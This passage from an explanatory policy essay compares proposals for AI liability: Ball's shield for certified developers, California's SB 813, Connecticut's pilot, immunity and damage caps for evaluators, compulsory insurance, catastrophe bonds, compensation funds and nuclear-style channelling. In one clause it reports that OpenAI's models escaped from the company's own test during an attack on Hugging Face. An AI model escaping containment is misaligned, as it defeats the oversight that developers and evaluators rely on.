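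Developers might all choose the most lenient certifying body. To discourage this, the government could revoke the licence of a negligent body, and every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body with careless clients.

The protection would cover developers only when others misuse their models. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer. OpenAI would have remained liable for the Hugging Face attack, because its models escaped from its own test. Ball would also still allow claims under statutes, so California's suit under its business-practices law could have gone ahead.

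Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks. Someone who loses money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company, because people can misuse a telephone in far more ways than its operator could pay for. He thinks the problem is worse for AI, since people use intelligence for everything and a court could call almost any misuse foreseeable. He also worries that victims will sue whichever company is richest. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, even if it had contributed little to the harm.

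The comparison with electricity is weaker on control. A power company can't tell whether a customer is running a fridge or a phishing operation, but a developer that hosts its own model can monitor its use and decide which requests it refuses. A victim might therefore be able to point to a cheap safeguard that the developer left out, as the cargo owners did with the tugboat's missing radio. Developers that publish their weights have much less control, and Ball fears that any liability rule would make them liable however careful they were.

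California considered a milder shield. An early version of SB 813 would have required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if its model was certified when the claimant was injured, unless the claimant proved otherwise. This rebuttable presumption would have added limited protection, because a claimant in a negligence case normally has to prove carelessness anyway. But it might have led judges to dismiss weak cases early and jurors to trust the certificate. The bill stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025.

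Governor Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026 without its proposed shield from lawsuits. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, states that the bill failed, but only the shield did. Under the signed text, which GovBuddy reproduces, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. The developer can tell the jury that it passed an audit, and the victim can reply that the audit didn't cover the feature that caused the injury. The law gives the auditor no immunity, and failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make a company liable.

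Connecticut has taken a similar approach. LawAI reports that the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs under its pilot, and that certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

The table shows how these schemes would apply if a criminal used a certified model to sabotage a factory and the developer had been careless but not grossly negligent.

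| Scheme | Effect of the certificate or audit | Can the factory's owner still win against the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Bars claims over misuse by others | No |
| Early version of SB 813 | Creates a presumption of reasonable care | Yes, by disproving the presumption |
| Connecticut's pilot | Helps the developer in court | Yes |
| SB 813 as enacted | Counts as one piece of evidence | Yes |

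Ball accepts that his shield could be weaker. For example, it might apply in full only to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that level, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption or no protection. Section 5(q) does the reverse for evaluators, protecting them only against the largest losses. Both choices have some logic, because a frontier developer may be able to pay for a large accident and should have a strong reason to prevent one, while most evaluators could neither pay for one nor buy enough insurance.

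### Would evaluators do better work with immunity?

The best argument for immunity is that nobody could afford to do the work without it. Even a small chance of an enormous judgment can make an evaluator's expected loss several times its fee, and an insurer would charge more than the expected loss to cover its own costs and the risk that its estimate is wrong. Even a careful IVO would have this problem, since neither it nor the insurer could be sure how a jury would judge its work after a disaster.

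Immunity could also bring more evaluators into a field that has too few. Airia, a software company, said that the liability shield in an earlier draft of the federal legislation would encourage outside auditors to enter the market. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will avoid the riskiest systems. Immunity could reduce this problem, because an IVO could then agree to evaluate a dangerous model without risking its own survival.

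Immunity might also make reports more candid. An IVO might believe that a safeguard is adequate but doubt how well it performs in long sessions. Without immunity, its lawyers may advise it to omit those doubts or obscure them with disclaimers, because a victim could use them to show that the IVO knew about the danger. The FRONTIER Act also exempts assessment reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests. But a victim who sues the developer could still ask a court for the full report, so the developer would have a reason to press the IVO for milder wording.

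Critics object that immunity leaves victims to bear the losses from other people's mistakes. An essay in the magazine Noema argues that companies feel freer to take risks if they don't bear the cost of the harm. It adds that existing law is already lenient, since AI developers are liable only if victims can prove that they failed to take well-established precautions. A shield would block even those claims in the cases it covers.

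The effect of immunity on an evaluator's care depends on the evaluator's size. A small IVO can't lose more than its few assets, so immunity removes only a modest incentive to be careful, and the threat of losing its licence may matter more. Immunity would spare a large accounting or consulting firm billions of dollars in possible liability, even though the firm could have compensated many victims. The argument that evaluators can't afford liability is much weaker for such firms, but section 5(q) protects every licensed IVO equally.

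Immunity for dishonest reports is even harder to defend. An honest IVO doesn't need protection from fraud claims to afford insurance, and its reports become less useful if readers suspect that it could lie without being held liable. Congress could keep the immunity for careless mistakes but let anyone who lost money because of a knowingly false report sue to recover their losses.

### What insurers cover now

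CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes insurers' caution about AI to a lack of information. Insurers often can't see which models a customer uses, what the customer uses them for, or whether its stated safeguards exist. The riskiest companies may therefore be the most eager to buy cover (adverse selection), and companies may take less care once insured (moral hazard).

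Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk to stop general business policies from covering injuries and damage arising from generative AI. An evaluator should check its policies for such wording, because a broad AI exclusion could leave almost all of its work uninsured.

Other insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI losses. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer such cover through Google Cloud, but describes such deals as exceptions. A commentator it quotes expects mandatory audits to help, because insurers could write clearer policies once someone had independently checked the risk. Evaluators would then make it easier for developers to get insurance, but would still struggle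 to get it themselves.

### Caps and compulsory insurance

A cap on damages would give evaluators some of the certainty of immunity while still letting victims sue. A statute could limit what an IVO owes for any one incident to $50 million, unless it had lied or been grossly negligent. After the attack on the power grid, the families of the 200 patients could recover up to $250,000 each from the IVO and claim the rest from the developer. An insurer would know the most it might have to pay. A cap would also avoid the sudden change at the 51st death, though legislators would have to choose a figure low enough for a small IVO to insure against and high enough for a large firm to take seriously.

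LawAI wants compulsory liability insurance for developers instead of reliance on IVOs. A developer chooses and pays its IVO, so a strict IVO may lose business. An insurer risks its own capital and may lose far more by being lenient. LawAI explains in another post that insurers often try to prevent accidents because safer customers let them charge lower premiums and win business from competitors, and because each accident prevented saves them money on policies they have already sold. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that monitor how people drive.

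The idea that insurers can help prevent losses is old. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, when much of the city was closely packed wooden houses. The insurer encouraged people to build in brick, spread advice on preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment.

It may take much longer for AI insurers to have that effect. CSIS notes that cyber insurance needed about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers who could price the risk did little to reduce it and never developed good ways to check what customers were doing. An insurer would also care only about losses up to its policy limit. If a developer had $500 million of cover, its insurer would have no financial reason to stop a $500 million accident from becoming a $5 billion one.

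Few insurers can test for themselves whether a model will attack a power grid, so they would probably still need evaluators. But the insurer could choose and pay the evaluator. It would want to hear about any problems, since it would have to pay for an accident caused by one the evaluator missed. As the evaluator's client, it could also sue over a careless report.

Compulsory insurance doesn't fit well with a shield for developers, because liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Under Ball's scheme, a certified developer would owe nothing to the pensioner whose money a fraudster stole, so its policy would pay the pensioner nothing.

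Some losses may be too large for any insurer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds as a condition of a licence. Investors might put $1 billion into a separate company, which would hold the money in safe assets while the developer paid them regular interest. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which could go towards compensation. Because the money would already be set aside, it would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. The difficult part is defining the catastrophe, since a bond that paid out only after a court had established the cause might take years to compensate anyone.

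### No-fault funds

Two American vaccine programmes show how a fund can compensate injured people without proof of fault. A tax on each dose funds the older programme, which covers most routine vaccines, such as those for measles and polio. The programme that accompanies the PREP Act's immunity covers medical products for public health emergencies and depends on money from Congress. It is less generous than the older one. According to the Congressional Research Service, it doesn't pay for lawyers or for pain and suffering, and claimants can't challenge its decisions in court.

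Ball cites estimates that victims receive about 50% of what defendants pay in tort cases, compared with about 85% under the programme for routine vaccines. Lawyers and administration take most of the rest. But a compensation fund can be efficient and still pay too little. A person who receives 85% of a $100,000 award is worse off than one who keeps half of a $1 million judgment.

For AI, a tax on computing power or on developers' revenue could replace the tax on doses. The fund would still need a way to decide what caused an injury. Doctors know roughly which reactions a particular vaccine can cause and how soon they appear, but a hospital may never find out whether an AI model or a human hacker shut down its computers. A flat tax also would not reward care, because a developer with excellent safeguards would pay the same rate as a reckless one. The fund could charge more to developers that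 do poorly in assessments, which would give evaluators' findings a direct financial effect.

### Sending every claim to one company

Nuclear law shields suppliers and inspectors from lawsuits while still giving victims a way to get compensation. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, international treaties from the 1960s, someone injured by an accident at a nuclear power station can generally claim only from the operator, but doesn't have to prove that it was careless. The operator must have insurance or another financial guarantee, and countries can cap what it owes. Under this system, which lawyers call channelling, a victim doesn't have to work out whether the reactor's designer, a valve supplier or an inspector made the mistake, and those companies don't each have to insure against the same disaster.

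Trout (2024) proposes something similar for the most serious AI risks. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, largely because they can prevent the harm most cheaply. Those that trained models above a certain size would have to join a government insurance programme, which would charge each according to its risk. The government would deal with developers directly, so it could use these charges to encourage safer behaviour. Trout accepts that the financial argument fails for risks to human survival, since no government could pay for those either.

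Channelling would protect an IVO about as well as section 5(q) does. But the families of the 200 patients could claim from the developer without proving negligence, and the developer's insurance would guarantee at least some of the money. The FRONTIER Act would protect the IVO, but the families would have to prove that the developer was negligent, and the developer wouldn't be required to have insurance.

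The main drawback of shielding evaluators and compute providers from lawsuits is that they would have less to fear from their own mistakes. The nuclear conventions let an operator recover money from a supplier if their contract says so, and AI law could do the same. A developer's contract could then make an IVO pay for gross negligence, up to an agreed sum, without affecting what victims received.

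AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of the nuclear operator. One company is in charge of a power station, but a developer might publish a model's weights, a second company might retrain the model, and a third might run it on rented chips. If the developer had to pay for any harm that resulted, it would be liable for changes it couldn't prevent. If only the company running the model had to pay, a frontier developer could avoid liability by letting a small start-up run its riskiest models. Compulsory insurance would make this harder, because the start-up would have to find an insurer willing to cover the model before running it.
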